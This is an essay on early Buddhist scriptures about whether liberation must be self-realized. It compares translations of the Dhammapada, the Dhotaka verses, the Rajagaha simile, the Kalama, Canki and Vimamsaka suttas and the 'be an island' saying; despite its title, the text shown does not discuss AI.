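# The Buddhist teaching that liberation must be self-realized, and what it implies for AI influence

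## What is liberation, and what did the Buddha say he could do for others?

Buddhism began in northern India around the fifth century BCE with the teaching of Siddhattha Gotama, whom his followers called the Buddha, "the awakened one". He taught that ordinary life involves suffering, that suffering has a cause, and that a person who removes the cause is permanently free of suffering. He said that he could explain how to do this but that his listeners had to do it themselves.

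Buddhists usually set out the teaching as four noble truths. In *Dhammapada 20*, Nārada attaches a task to each: to comprehend suffering, eradicate its cause, realize its end and develop the path that leads there. The cause of suffering is craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst") for pleasure, for continued existence or for annihilation. Early Buddhists held that craving makes each life painful and also leads to rebirth. Liberation (*nibbāna*, in Sanskrit *nirvāṇa*) is the permanent end of craving, hatred and delusion, and so of suffering.

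The path has eight parts: right understanding, thought, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration. Good conduct and meditation prepare the mind for insight (*paññā*), a direct understanding that things are impermanent and unsatisfactory and that no permanent, controlling self is found in a person (the doctrine of non-self, *anattā*). Insight uproots craving. Nārada adds that the four truths hold whether or not a Buddha ever appears, and that Buddhas reveal them. On this account, a Buddha discovers the truths but cannot change them.

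The passages below all come from the Pali canon, the oldest complete record of this teaching. Monks recited it from memory for centuries before they wrote it down. Its discourses, called suttas, present the words of the Buddha and his close disciples. The canon is the scripture of Theravāda, the Buddhism of Sri Lanka and most of mainland Southeast Asia. Mahāyāna, the other large family of traditions, took shape around the beginning of the common era and spread through East Asia and Tibet. Its followers accept many more scriptures and commonly aim to become Buddhas for the sake of all beings. Some of them also believe that a Buddha plays a far larger part in other people's liberation.

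### Who "only" points the way

The *Dhammapada* is an anthology of verses that tradition ascribes to the Buddha. The Pali version has 423 verses (Ānandajoti, 2025, *Udānavarga*). People who want to show that liberation is one's own work generally quote verse 276, often in Buddharakkhita's translation (1985, *The Dhammapada*): "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way."

The Pali is shorter: *tumhehi kiccaṃ ātappaṃ, akkhātāro tathāgatā*. National Taiwan University publishes a word-by-word grammar of the line. *Tumhehi* is "by you", in the plural. *Kiccaṃ* is an adjective made from the verb "to do", and it describes something one must or ought to do. *Ātappaṃ* is exertion. *Akkhātāro* means speakers or proclaimers, and *tathāgatā* is the plural of the title the Buddha used for himself, literally "thus gone". The second clause has no verb, so the reader supplies "are". A literal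 translation would be, "Exertion is to be done by you; Tathāgatas are proclaimers."

No Pali word there means "only", but translators regularly add it. *Chapter 20. The Path; Maggavaggo (Dhp.273-289)*, a parallel edition, has six English versions side by side. Nārada has "only teachers", and the nineteenth-century philologist Max Müller has "only preachers". The American monk Thanissaro writes that Tathāgatas "simply point out the way", and Varado that Buddhas "do but point the Way". The last two also add "the way". That addition has more basis, because in the previous verse the Buddha uses the same verb to say that he has proclaimed the path.

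"Only" is a fair guess at the tone, though the Pali half-line about the Tathāgatas has no word for it. The word *va* (short for *eva*, "just" or "only") appears two verses earlier, where the Buddha calls the eightfold path the only one. Its absence here proves little, because the half-line already has the eight syllables that the metre allows. The contrast between "by you" and "Tathāgatas" also limits the Tathāgatas' role to some extent. But "only" turns a statement of something Buddhas do into a statement of everything they do, so a reader who builds an argument on that word is relying on something the translators added.

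According to the last line of the verse, those who enter the path and meditate will be released from the bond of Māra, the tempter who stands for death and desire. The verb is also passive in Pali, and the line doesn't name anyone who releases them.

"You must do it yourself" can mean that other people *cannot* do it for you, or that they *may not*, because doing so would be wrong or would break a rule. Verse 276 by itself has neither meaning. The word *kiccaṃ* assigns the listeners a task, much as a coach might tell a runner that the running is hers to do. Nobody could run in her place, but that follows from what running is, not from the coach's words. The Taiwanese commentary goes further than the verse, adding that nobody will do it for us and that no teacher will pull us out of the swamp by a miracle.

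### Purity and release

Verse 165 comes closer to a plain "cannot". It begins by saying that a person does evil by himself and defiles himself by it, and that he also leaves evil undone by himself. The last line is *nāñño aññaṃ visodhaye*. In the *End Notes* to his translation, Thanissaro gives it two meanings at once: "No one purifies another. No other purifies one." The first is addressed to someone who hopes to purify another person, and the second to someone waiting to be purified by another.

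The last line of verse 165 is ambiguous in Pali in a way the English doesn't show. Its verb, *visodhaye*, is an optative, a form used both for what could happen and for what should. Buddharakkhita translates the same word in verse 281 as an instruction: "Let him purify these three courses of action". On grammar alone, then, the line in 165 could mean that one person *should* not purify another. The context makes this very unlikely. The preceding lines describe how people become defiled or pure through their own deeds, so "cannot purify another" fits much better than a prohibition.

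In this verse, being pure means not having done evil oneself, so no one can purify another, however powerful they are. Suppose a friend talks a man out of a theft. The man may owe his clean record to that conversation, but his record is clean because he did not steal, and the friend could not do that for him. The verse therefore leaves room for a great deal of help. But it is about conduct, and it applies to liberation only if uprooting craving, like refraining from evil, is something no one else can do for a person.

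An early Buddhist commentator thought that it did. He cites verse 165 to explain a passage in the *Sutta Nipāta*, which the introduction to a modern translation describes as a collection of 72 discourses, many of them in verse. In the last chapter, young brahmins question the Buddha, and one of them, Dhotaka, asks to hear him speak so that he can train for his own nibbāna. The Buddha tells him in that case to be ardent. The Pali is *ātappaṃ karohi*, "make exertion", with the same noun as in Dhammapada 276. Dhotaka then pays homage to the Buddha as the all-seeing one and begs the Buddha to free him from perplexity.

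In verse 1064 the Buddha declines Dhotaka's request for release. Bodhi, in *The Questions of Dhotaka*, translates the opening as "I will not be able to free anyone in the world" who is still perplexed. The Buddha adds that Dhotaka will cross the flood by understanding the supreme teaching. Dhotaka then asks the Buddha to teach him, out of compassion, and the Buddha agrees at once and describes a peace that one can know in this life and not by hearsay.

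Whether the Buddha says "cannot" or "will not" here depends partly on the manuscripts. Bodhi reports in a note that the Burmese edition has *sahissāmi*, "I will be able", while the Sri Lankan and European editions have *gamissāmi*, "I will go". With *gamissāmi*, the Buddha says he will not go about freeing anyone, which describes his intention rather than his ability. Bodhi follows the Burmese text and notes that the philologist K. R. Norman also preferred it. Their preference makes "cannot" the stronger candidate, but choosing between the readings is still a matter of judgment.

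The *Niddesa* is a commentary old enough to have entered the canon itself. The English version in Wikipitaka's *Dhotaka* gives three explanations without choosing among them. The first is that the Buddha is unable to pull out someone whom the arrow of doubt has struck. The second is a policy of not exerting himself for people who are unwilling, faithless or slack. The third is that there is no other liberator, and those who get free do so by their own strength and effort. This is the effort claim, that each person must do the practice that leads to liberation.

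He supports all this with three quotations, including verse 165 and a saying that a man sunk in a quagmire cannot pull out someone else who is sunk in it. The saying is weak evidence about the Buddha, because it concerns a helper who is himself stuck, which a Buddha is not.

Translators also differ about whom the Buddha cannot free. In Thanissaro's version, *Dhotaka's Questions*, the Buddha can release no one from perplexity. Bodhi takes the Pali word to describe the person, so that the Buddha cannot free anyone who is still in doubt. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Dhotakamāṇavapucchā* agrees with Bodhi and adds in a note that confidence is the basis for making an effort. If that note is right, the obstacle is that a doubter does not begin to make the effort. On Thanissaro's version the obstacle is deeper, because no one can take away another person's perplexity. The modern Theravāda monk Bhikkhu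 Pesala, in his notes to *Dhotaka Māṇava Pucchā*, reads the verse to mean that the Buddha cannot free even a follower who has complete faith in him and implores him with the utmost respect. He writes that faith alone is insufficient and only the maturing of insight liberates. He also suggests that Dhotaka says "if possible, free me" where other translators find the Buddha's clan name, Sakya, though he hesitates to differ from them. On his reading, the exchange is from the start about what a Buddha can do.

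### The road to Rājagaha

The fullest treatment is in discourse 107 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the canon's collection of middle-length discourses. Moggallāna, a brahmin and accountant, visits the Buddha near the city of Sāvatthī. He has noticed that people learn most things in stages, much as a staircase goes up step by step. Brahmins and archers train gradually, and he starts his own apprentices on "one one, two twos" and works up to a hundred. He asks whether the Buddha can describe a gradual training of the same kind.

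The Buddha says he trains monks in stages, and compares himself to a horse trainer who first gets a thoroughbred used to the bit. He starts a new monk on ethical conduct and the monastic rules. When the monk has managed that, the Buddha tells him to guard his senses, then to eat in moderation, to stay wakeful, and to be mindful in everything he does. The monk then goes to a secluded place, clears his mind of five hindrances (covetousness, ill will, sluggishness, restlessness and doubt) and enters four states of meditation, each deeper than the last.

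Moggallāna then asks whether all the disciples who receive this instruction reach nibbāna. The Buddha replies that some do and some do not. Moggallāna asks why their results differ when the same three conditions hold for every disciple: nibbāna exists, the way to it exists, and the Buddha is there as adviser.

The Buddha answers by asking Moggallāna whether he knows the road to Rājagaha, a large city some way off, and Moggallāna says he does. The Buddha then asks him to imagine two men who want to know the way. Moggallāna tells each to follow this road to a certain village, then on to a certain market town, until he sees the parks and ponds of Rājagaha. One man takes a wrong road and ends up going west, while the other arrives safely. The Buddha asks why one of them failed, when the city exists, the road exists, and Moggallāna was there to advise them both.

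In Horner's translation of the *Ganakamoggallana Sutta*, Moggallāna asks, "What can I, good Gotama, do in this matter?" and says that he is one who shows the way. The Buddha gives the same answer about himself, asking what he can do and saying that a Tathāgata is one who shows the way. The Pali word is *maggakkhāyī*, "way-shower", again without an "only". Of the four English translations that tipitaka.theravada.su sets beside the Pali, this time just one, Upalavanna's, adds "only".

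When the Buddha asks "What can I do?", he plainly means that the result is beyond his control. He doesn't forbid anyone to do more or say that it would be wrong to try. But the simile supports this "cannot" less well than it seems to, because a man who gives directions could do more if he chose. He could walk with the traveller or drive him to the city gate in a cart, and the traveller would still reach Rājagaha. If liberation were like that, the Buddha's inability would only reflect how far he was willing to go. To get a real "cannot" from the simile, one has to add that nobody can be driven to nibbāna, and the Buddha does not argue for this in the discourse. Verse 165 comes closer to giving a reason, with the idea that a person's purity is made of what that person does.

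The simile also doesn't explain why the first man went west. He may have misheard, been careless, or lost interest. After the Buddha finishes, Moggallāna offers an explanation. He says that some people become monks without faith, to make a living. They are deceitful, greedy, lazy and scatterbrained, and Gotama does not live together with them. Others enter from faith, guard their senses and work hard, and Gotama does live with them. This account attributes the difference to the disciples' character and diligence, and the discourse ends without the Buddha commenting on it.

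The Buddha does more than the word "way-shower" may suggest. In the first half of the conversation, he selects each exercise and waits until the monk has done it before giving the next. The word for his own role, *samādapetā*, is also stronger than Horner's "adviser". It comes from a verb for getting someone to take a thing up, and in the translation by the Australian monk Sujato, which Reading Faithfully's *Gaṇakamoggallānasutta* prints beside the Pali, the Buddha is present "to encourage them". He does a good deal to move people along the road, but he says he cannot make them arrive.

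These passages lean towards the claim that nobody can liberate another person, rather than a prohibition on doing so. This makes some difference, because a single counterexample would refute the claim, while a prohibition would still stand if someone broke it.

### Effort, knowledge and reliance

"You must do it yourself" also combines three claims about the person who seeks liberation. The effort claim is that each person must do the work themselves. The knowledge claim is that each person must see the truth directly and not take it on another's word. The reliance claim is that no one should take another person as their refuge. The traveller to Rājagaha shows that someone can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. He walks every step of the road himself, but he relies heavily on Moggallāna's directions, and until he arrives he has only Moggallāna's word about the city.

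The claim that people must make the effort themselves appears in Dhammapada 276, the Rājagaha simile, and the Buddha's first reply to Dhotaka. It also appears in a moral form in Dhammapada 165, where "effort" means what one does and refrains from doing.

The second half of Sutta Nipāta 1064 is about understanding, though readers often group the verse with these passages. Dhotaka crosses the flood by coming to know the teaching, and the peace the Buddha then describes is "no matter of hearsay". This is the knowledge claim, which also appears in Dhammapada 277 to 279, where a person turns away from suffering when he sees with wisdom that conditioned things are impermanent and unsatisfactory and that all things are without a self. Popular writers more often cite the Kalama Sutta for this claim, a discourse on what to do when teachers disagree. Of the three claims, this one has the strongest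 grounds for saying "cannot", because a teacher can give a student every reason for a conclusion and still can't see its truth for them.

The usual texts for the reliance claim are the Buddha's saying that his followers should be islands to themselves and Dhammapada 160, which Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Book XII. Self, Atta Vagga* translates as "self is the refuge of self". Thanissaro's translation, reproduced by the Vipassana Fellowship (2012), is that your own self is your own "mainstay". The Pali noun in the verse is *nātha*, a protector, which is not the word Buddhists use when they "go for refuge" to the Buddha, his teaching and his community. "Should not" makes sense here, unlike in the other two cases, because people can rely on someone else and a teacher may have reason to warn them against it.

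None of the four main passages contains such a warning, and other discourses in the canon give companions a definite role. Thanissaro (1997), in *The Dhammapada*, cites one that lists four things a person needs for a first taste of the goal, two of which depend on somebody else: keeping company with people of integrity, hearing what they teach, thinking about how it applies to one's own life, and practising accordingly. Moggallāna, after hearing the Buddha say that he cannot bring anyone to nibbāna, replies that the Buddha's advice is the best of the day and goes to him for refuge for the rest of his life.

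## Does the Kalama Sutta tell people to trust only their own judgment?

The Kalama Sutta, the usual popular source for the knowledge claim, is discourse 65 in the "Book of the Threes" of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the canon's collection of numbered discourses. In it, the Buddha tells a group of townspeople not to go by tradition, scripture or a teacher's authority, and to act on what they know for themselves. The advice is odder than many modern readers think. They take it to mean that people should believe only what they have checked, but the townspeople end the conversation by becoming the Buddha's followers for life.

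### The conversation at Kesaputta

The Buddha was travelling through Kosala when he came to Kesaputta, a town of the Kalama people. Tan (2004), in *Kesa,puttiya Sutta*, reports from the old commentary that the town stood at the edge of a forest, where wandering teachers stopped for the night and gave talks. The Kalamas had heard many of them. In Bodhi's translation, printed in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, they complain that each visitor explains his own doctrine and disparages everyone else's, so they are unsure which of them speak the truth.

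The Buddha tells the Kalamas it is fitting for them to doubt, then names ten grounds they should not go by. The translations here are Bodhi's, and the explanations draw mainly on Tan.

| Ground | Pali | Accepting something because... |
|---|---|---|
| Oral tradition | *anussava* | people have passed it down by word of mouth since ancient times, as brahmins did with their hymns |
| Lineage of teaching | *paramparā* | it comes through an unbroken line of teachers |
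| Hearsay | *itikirā* | people generally say so |
| A collection of scriptures | *piṭakasampadāna* | it stands in a sacred text |
| Logical reasoning | *takkahetu* | pure logic leads to it |
| Inferential reasoning | *nayahetu* | it follows from something else one believes |
| Reasoned cogitation | *ākāraparivitakka* | one has thought about the reasons and it seems valid |
| Acceptance of a view after pondering it | *diṭṭhinijjhānakkhanti* | one has turned it over in one's mind and finds it convincing |
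| The seeming competence of a speaker | *bhabbarūpatā* | the speaker looks like an expert |
| "The ascetic is our guru" | *samaṇo no garu* | it comes from a teacher one respects |

The Buddha then gives four criteria. The Kalamas should abandon things when they know for themselves that they are unwholesome and blameworthy, that the wise censure them, and that they lead to harm and suffering for anyone who takes them up. They should live by things they know to be wholesome and blameless, that the wise praise, and that lead to welfare and happiness.

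The Buddha applies this to greed, hatred and delusion. He asks whether greed, when it arises in a person, leads to that person's welfare or harm, and the Kalamas say harm. They agree that a greedy man kills, steals, commits adultery, lies and gets others to do the same, and that he will suffer for it for a long time. They give the same answers about hatred and delusion, and the opposite answers about the absence of all three. Bodhi remarks in a note on dhamma.gift that, since nibbāna is the end of all three, the Kalamas have affirmed the aim of the Buddha's teaching from their own experience, without the Buddha having to insist on it.

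Last, the Buddha describes a disciple who is free of longing and ill will and who extends loving-kindness, compassion, joy and equanimity to the whole world. This disciple has four assurances. If there is another world where deeds have results, he can expect a good rebirth. If there isn't, he still lives happily in this one. If evil comes to those who do evil, he has nothing to fear, because he has done none. If it doesn't, he is still pure. The Kalamas praise the teaching and go for refuge to the Buddha, his teaching and his community of monks.

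### A charter of free inquiry

The Sri Lankan monk Soma subtitled his translation of the *Kalama Sutta* "The Buddha's Charter of Free Inquiry". His preface includes a story about Moncure Conway, an American writer visiting Colombo, who went with the solicitor general, Ponnambalam Ramanathan, to hear a senior monk explain the discourse. Ramanathan whispered to Conway that it was strange for two men of such different religions to sit together listening to a sermon in favour of free thought.

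Good evidence supports Soma's reading. The Buddha approves of the Kalamas' doubt, and when he rules out relying on scripture and respected teachers, he makes no exception for his own tradition. He asks questions that lead the Kalamas to state his conclusions themselves. Soma also points to the four assurances, which give a person reason to live well whether or not there is a life after this one. He takes them to show how far the Buddha lets people suspend judgment.

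But four of the ten grounds are forms of reasoning. Someone who trusts only their own judgment will mostly rely on logic, inference and views they have thought over, all of which the Buddha puts on the same list as hearsay. Soma's translation obscures this. It has "specious reasoning" where Bodhi has "reasoned cogitation", and "a bias towards a notion" where Bodhi has the acceptance of a view, so the Buddha seems to warn only against thinking badly. The Pali terms describe ordinary careful thought and have no word for "specious" or "bias".

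The Buddha most likely means that none of the ten is enough by itself. He can't be banning reasoning altogether, because he reasons with the Kalamas himself, arguing that greed leads to killing and killing leads to suffering, so they should give up greed. He can't be banning other people's opinions either, since one of his criteria is what the wise censure or praise. The Pali sentence has no verb for "go". It literally reads, "Come, Kalamas, not by oral tradition, not by lineage", and so on, and according to Tan the commentary supplies "do not accept". According to the introduction to another translation, *To the Kālāmas*, people should not follow traditions simply because they are traditions, or their own preferences simply because these seem logical. It says they should see what results a belief has in practice, and then check with wise people in case they have misjudged the results. "Simply"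 is an addition, much like the "only" that translators put into Dhammapada 276, but here the reader needs some such word, because otherwise the Buddha would be breaking his own rule a few lines after stating it.

A Chinese version of the discourse lacks the ten grounds. In Dharma Pearls' translation, *The Medium Discourses*, the Buddha tells the Kalamas "don't have this doubt" and says that their doubt comes from a lack of pure knowledge. According to Bodhi's notes on dhamma.gift, he then teaches them what he knows and does not ask them to judge for themselves. Bodhi suggests, plausibly, that someone may have revised an older text like the Pali at a time when Buddhists regarded the Buddha as beyond question. The ten grounds do occur twice in the Pali canon, since the Buddha also gives them to a man named Bhaddiya, who has heard that the Buddha converts people by magic.

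### Advice for people who were not yet followers

In *A Look at the Kalama Sutta*, Bodhi agrees that the Buddha encourages investigation, but he objects to readers who turn the whole teaching into "a freethinker's kit to truth". He argues that the Kalamas came to the Buddha for counsel, not for guidance to liberation. The Buddha therefore left out the four noble truths, which he taught to people who already had faith in him, and gave the Kalamas advice they could check at once. Someone who finds that this advice works has reason to trust the Buddha more, and can then reasonably take his word on matters they can't yet check, such as rebirth, until insight replaces trust.

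Much of the discourse fits the view that the Kalamas were not the Buddha's disciples. When they arrive, some bow, some exchange greetings, and some sit down without a word, which is not how a group of disciples behaves. Tan adds that the Buddha does not give them his usual "progressive talk", which begins with generosity and morality and leads to the four truths when a listener is ready. Bodhi also thinks the Kalamas were really troubled by whether rebirth and karma are real. He infers this from the four assurances, because the Kalamas mention neither rebirth nor karma in their question. The Chinese version supports his inference, because in it the Buddha tells them that they lack the knowledge to say whether there is an afterlife.

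It is harder to show that the advice was *only* for outsiders. The Buddha doesn't say that scripture or logic becomes a safe basis for belief once a person has joined him, and it is difficult to see why it would, since hearsay, for example, can mislead monks too. Bodhi explains well why the Buddha left the four truths out of this conversation, but his explanation gives no reason to think the ten warnings stop applying afterward.

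### Who speaks the truth?

Evans (2007), in *Doubting the Kālāma-Sutta*, begins with the Kalamas' question, which is *who* speaks the truth rather than what is true or how one finds out. The Pali could mean "who is being honest?" or "whose statements are correct?", and Evans thinks the Kalamas didn't separate the two, because they were looking for a teacher to follow. The Chinese version, at least in Dharma Pearls' translation, focuses even more on persons, since the Kalamas want to know which visitor is genuine and which is a fraud. Evans also suggests that they hoped for a kind of sacred power, which people of the time expected to gain by giving gifts to a truly holy man. This suggestion is speculative, since the Kalamas bring no gifts in the discourse, although in the commentary they arrive with ghee, butter and drinks.

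His argument about what the Kalamas are supposed to know is stronger. They complained about doctrines, but the Buddha speaks of things that one can "abandon" or "live in accordance with", and his examples are attitudes such as greed, hatred and delusion. The Kalamas learn that some attitudes are good and others bad, but not how to find out whether a doctrine is true. The afterlife is the one doctrinal question that comes up, and the four assurances let them live well without answering it.

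Evans also finds the criteria circular. To find out what the wise praise, the Kalamas must know who the wise are, which is close to what they came to ask. He thinks "blameworthy" brings in popular opinion too, but this is less convincing, since an act can deserve blame when nobody blames it. His point about consequences is stronger. In the Buddha's view, much of the harm a deed does to the doer comes in later lives, where ordinary people can't observe it. The Buddha also wouldn't want anyone to kill just to learn the consequences. When the Kalamas agree that a greedy man will suffer for a long time, they are probably relying partly on what they grew up believing.

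At the end of the sutta, the Kalamas take refuge in the Buddha instead of going away to investigate. Evans calls this an act of faith, and it does go well beyond what they have established, which is only that three attitudes are harmful. But they have answered a long series of questions by then, so their faith follows some thought. Their words are also a stock ending. Moggallāna takes refuge for life in much the same way after the simile of the road to Rājagaha, so the formula is weak evidence about the Kalamas in particular.

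Evans makes two smaller suggestions. He says "when you know for yourselves" might mean "should you come to feel", which would leave more room for faith, though he admits that the grammar doesn't prove it. He also suggests that the knower could be the community and not each person in it, because the Buddha says "you" in the plural, but a speaker facing a crowd would use the plural anyway.

### From faith to seeing

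In the Caṅkī Sutta, discourse 95 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the Buddha discusses how to find a trustworthy teacher. Kāpaṭhika, a sixteen-year-old brahmin student, asks the Buddha what he thinks of the brahmins' conclusion that their ancient hymns alone are true. In Thanissaro's translation, *Canki Sutta*, the Buddha responds by asking whether any living brahmin, any teacher in the last seven generations, or any of the seers who composed the hymns has ever said, "This I know; this I see." Kāpaṭhika says no, and the Buddha concludes that the brahmins are like a row of blind men, each holding on to the one in front.

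This complaint about tradition is more precise than the one at Kesaputta. The problem is that nobody in the row can see. If the man at the front could see, holding on to him would be sensible, so the simile leaves room for relying on the word of someone who knows.

Kāpaṭhika answers that the brahmins go by tradition as well as conviction. The Buddha then lists five grounds for belief that can turn out right or wrong: conviction, liking, unbroken tradition, reasoning by analogy, and agreement through pondering views. Ñanamoli, in *Canki Sutta*, translates the first as "faith". Three of the five are also among the Kalamas' ten grounds. The Buddha says that people may have firm faith in something false and no faith in something true, and that the same applies to the other four. He never gave the Kalamas this reason for not relying on their ten grounds. People can still have faith, he says, but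 they should say "this is my faith" without claiming that everything else is wrong. Tan, in *Canki Sutta*, describes this as accepting a belief only as a provisional step towards knowledge.

To get beyond belief, a person first examines a teacher. The Buddha imagines a householder watching a monk who lives near his village. The householder asks whether greed, aversion or delusion might lead the monk to claim knowledge he doesn't have, or to urge people to do something that will harm them. The Kalamas agreed that these three attitudes are harmful, so they too could judge their visitors this way, though the Buddha didn't point it out.

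If the monk passes, the householder places faith in him, which is the first of twelve steps. The householder then visits the monk, stays close to him, listens, hears the teaching, remembers it, works out what it means, and comes to agree with it through pondering. He feels a desire to act on it, becomes willing, weighs it up and exerts himself. Through this exertion he realizes the truth and sees it with discernment. Faith and agreement through pondering were both on the list of things that can turn out false, but here they are steps toward knowledge. The Buddha objects to stopping at them. He also says that each step depends on the one before, so the exertion each person needs to attain the truth depends on first having faith in a teacher.

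The householder's test is more likely to expose a greedy impostor than a sincere teacher who is wrong, and a listener who shares the teacher's delusion is unlikely to notice it. Evans raises a similar worry about followers whose teacher makes them more ignorant. The later steps help somewhat, because the householder goes on to examine the teaching as well as the teacher.

In discourse 47 of the same collection, the Vīmaṃsaka Sutta, the Buddha invites this kind of examination of himself. In Ñanamoli and Bodhi's translation, *Vīmaṁsakasutta*, a monk who can't read minds should investigate whether the Buddha is fully enlightened. He watches what the Buddha does and listens to what he says, looking for anything impure or inconsistent. The commentary compares this to working out from ripples that there are fish in the water. The monk asks how long the Buddha has been like this, whether fame has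 spoiled him, and whether he avoids sensual pleasures out of fear or because he no longer wants them. He then asks the Buddha directly about impurity. He goes to the Buddha for teaching only after that, and when he has confirmed some of it by direct knowledge, he concludes that the Buddha is enlightened.

The Buddha describes the resulting faith as "supported by reasons, rooted in vision". The Pali word for "reasons", *ākāra*, is also the first part of the term for the "reasoned cogitation" that he told the Kalamas not to go by. Here, though, the monk's reasons include what he has seen of the teaching for himself.

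Anālayo (2010), in *The Scope of Free Inquiry*, thinks this discourse represents free inquiry better than the Kalama Sutta does, because it subjects the Buddha himself to scrutiny. It also has firmer textual support, since the Chinese version has the same main stages. In the Chinese, the investigator calls the Buddha "this venerable one" from the start, as he would any monk. Anālayo argues that this wording is probably older, because reciters could easily have replaced it with a grander title but were unlikely to do the reverse. He describes the investigator as a prospective disciple. In the text, though, the Buddha is speaking to monks about a monk, which also makes it harder to argue that such inquiry is only for outsiders.

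The inquiry is less open than it sounds, because every question comes with an answer in the Buddha's favour, and he never tells the monk what to do if he finds a fault. The Buddha denies being impure, but an impostor would too. By the end, no god or human being could shake the monk's faith. Anālayo notes that another scholar, Colin Edwards, finds such faith at odds with freedom of thought, but replies that the monk has by then reached the first stage of awakening, so his certainty is the product of inquiry. That is a fair answer if the monk has seen the truth, but if he only believes he has, he may feel just as certain.

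### What each person still has to see

The claim that people can know the truth for themselves, without relying on faith, holds for the end of the path. Its best support is in two short passages that Soma prints beside his translation. In one, a monk tells his friend Saviṭṭha that he knows, "apart from faith", liking, tradition and reasoning, that ageing and death are due to birth. In the other, the Buddha describes a monk who sees something and knows, without needing faith or argument, whether greed, hatred or delusion is present in him at that moment. The Buddha says that in this way a monk can declare that he has finished the path. Dhammapada 97 calls the supreme person "faithless", which Anālayo takes to mean that, through realization, that person no longer relies on faith.

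On this version of the claim, people may trust a teacher for most of the path, provided they have examined the teacher and don't mistake their trust for knowledge. This is more permissive than the popular reading of the Kalama Sutta, on which people should believe nothing they haven't checked. It is also stricter, because their own reasoning is not enough for liberation, and neither is the teacher's word. Someone who accepts from the Buddha that all things are impermanent, and can argue for it well, does not yet have the insight that uproots craving.

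## What does "be an island unto yourself" ask of someone who has no fixed self?

Near the end of his life, the Buddha told his attendant Ānanda that the monks should live as islands to themselves and as their own refuge, with no other refuge. The reliance claim, that no one should take another person as their refuge, rests mainly on this teaching. It sounds like advice to depend on nobody, and it is surprising from a teacher who denied that people have a permanent self.

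### The teacher's fist

The saying comes from the Mahāparinibbāna Sutta, discourse 16 of the *Dīgha Nikāya* (the canon's collection of long discourses), which recounts the Buddha's last year. Tan (2008), in *Sutta Discovery 9*, reports that the French scholar André Bareau compared six versions of the narrative and concluded that it grew over several centuries. The saying also occurs in several other discourses, so it doesn't depend on the age of this one narrative.

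The Buddha was eighty and spending the rainy season near the city of Vesālī when he fell dangerously ill. In Thanissaro's translation, *Teaching by Example*, Ānanda tells the Buddha after his recovery that during the illness his own body felt "as if it were drugged" and he lost his bearings. Ānanda was comforted by the thought that the Buddha would not die before making some pronouncement about the community of monks.

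The Buddha asks what more the monks expect of him. He has taught everything openly, without separate inner and outer versions for different people. He has no *ācariyamuṭṭhi*, which Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Sickness* translates as a "teacher's fist", a hand closed over a lesson the teacher is withholding. Someone who thinks he should lead the community, or that it depends on him, might leave it instructions, but the Buddha does not think of himself that way. He says he is old, and in Pariyatti's *Be an Island within yourselves!* he compares his body to a worn-out cart that keeps going only because of its wrappings.

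The Buddha *had* led the monks in most ordinary senses. He gave them their rules and, as he told Moggallāna, trained them stage by stage. So he probably means he will leave no final orders and appoint no heir. Later in the same discourse he tells the monks that the teaching and the monastic discipline will be their teacher when he is gone.

The island saying follows, and it begins with "therefore". The monks can manage without a successor because the Buddha has already told them all they need to know. So the self-reliance he recommends presupposes a great deal of earlier help.

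### Island or lamp?

Many English readers know the saying as "be ye lamps unto yourselves", from an early translation by T. W. and C. A. F. Rhys Davids. The Pali word *dīpa* allows both translations because it corresponds to two Sanskrit words, *dvīpa* (island) and *dīpa* (lamp).

Most of the evidence Tan collects favours "island". The Pali commentary explains that the monks should make themselves like an island in the great ocean. Two Sanskrit texts, the *Mahāvastu* and a version of the Mahāparinibbāna Sutta found at Turfan in Central Asia, have *dvīpa*, "island". The Tibetan translators used *gling*, "island", rather than their word for a lamp. A Dharmapada in Gāndhārī, a language of ancient north-west India, also has "island", but it is a collection of verses, so it is less direct evidence for the wording of this conversation. Two early Chinese translators wrote "light" or "lamp-light",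 but a third, Guṇabhadra, wrote "island".

The Sanskrit texts are strong evidence because anyone writing in Sanskrit had to choose one word or the other, but they may record an early editor's interpretation. The next word in the sentence is a better guide, because the Buddha pairs *dīpa* with "refuge". Buddhist texts often describe suffering and rebirth as a flood, as the Buddha did when he told Dhotaka how to cross it, and a person in a flood can take refuge on an island but not on a lamp.

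The choice between "lamp" and "island" affects what the saying means. If each monk were a lamp, he would light his own way, and the saying would support the idea that the truth is already inside him. An island is a place the water can't reach. Pariyatti's translation has "an island within", which partly restores the suggestion of an inner source, but the Pali has no word for "within".

### Two refuges and one practice

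The Buddha immediately adds that the monks should have the teaching as their island and refuge, again with no other. Taken literally, the two instructions conflict, because a monk whose only refuge is himself can't also take refuge in the teaching. The Buddha then asks how a monk does this and gives a single answer for both instructions.

In Sujato's translation, the monk meditates by observing the four foundations of mindfulness: his body, his feelings, his mind and "principles", which other translators call mental contents or mind-objects. He does this while "keen, aware, and mindful" and free of covetousness and displeasure towards the world. The Buddha says this is how the monk is his own refuge and how the teaching is his refuge.

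Suppose a monk notices a painful feeling and watches it without resentment. He learned to do this from someone else, but no one else can do the watching for him, so he relies on both the teaching and himself. This doesn't require him to live alone or stop asking for advice.

The old commentary merges the two refuges by saying that "self" here means the teaching. Tan quotes Bodhi's objection that this overlooks the obvious point that the Buddha is urging self-reliance. Bodhi is right, because if "yourself" only meant "the teaching", the Buddha would be giving the same advice twice and leaving out the person who has to follow it.

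Velez de Cea (2000), in *The Significance of the Injunction to Hold Oneself and the Dhamma*, compares the island with the image of a pasture. In discourse 26 of the same collection, the Buddha follows the saying with advice to keep to one's own pasture, where Māra can't catch his prey. Elsewhere he identifies this pasture with the four foundations of mindfulness. The ground that "belongs to others" is the attraction of sights, sounds, smells, tastes and things to touch. If the two images match, as Velez de Cea argues, a monk leaves his island when he chases pleasures, but he can question a teacher without leaving it.

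Velez de Cea also observes that the Buddha usually gives this advice to people shaken by illness or death. When the senior disciple Sāriputta died and Ānanda was distraught, the Buddha pointed out that Sāriputta had not taken the path with him. He repeated the advice after a second leading disciple died. Monks had turned to both men as islands and refuges when they wanted a teaching explained, and the Buddha praised the two men and did not blame the monks for consulting them. Velez de Cea concludes that disciples must become their own refuge once their teacher is gone.

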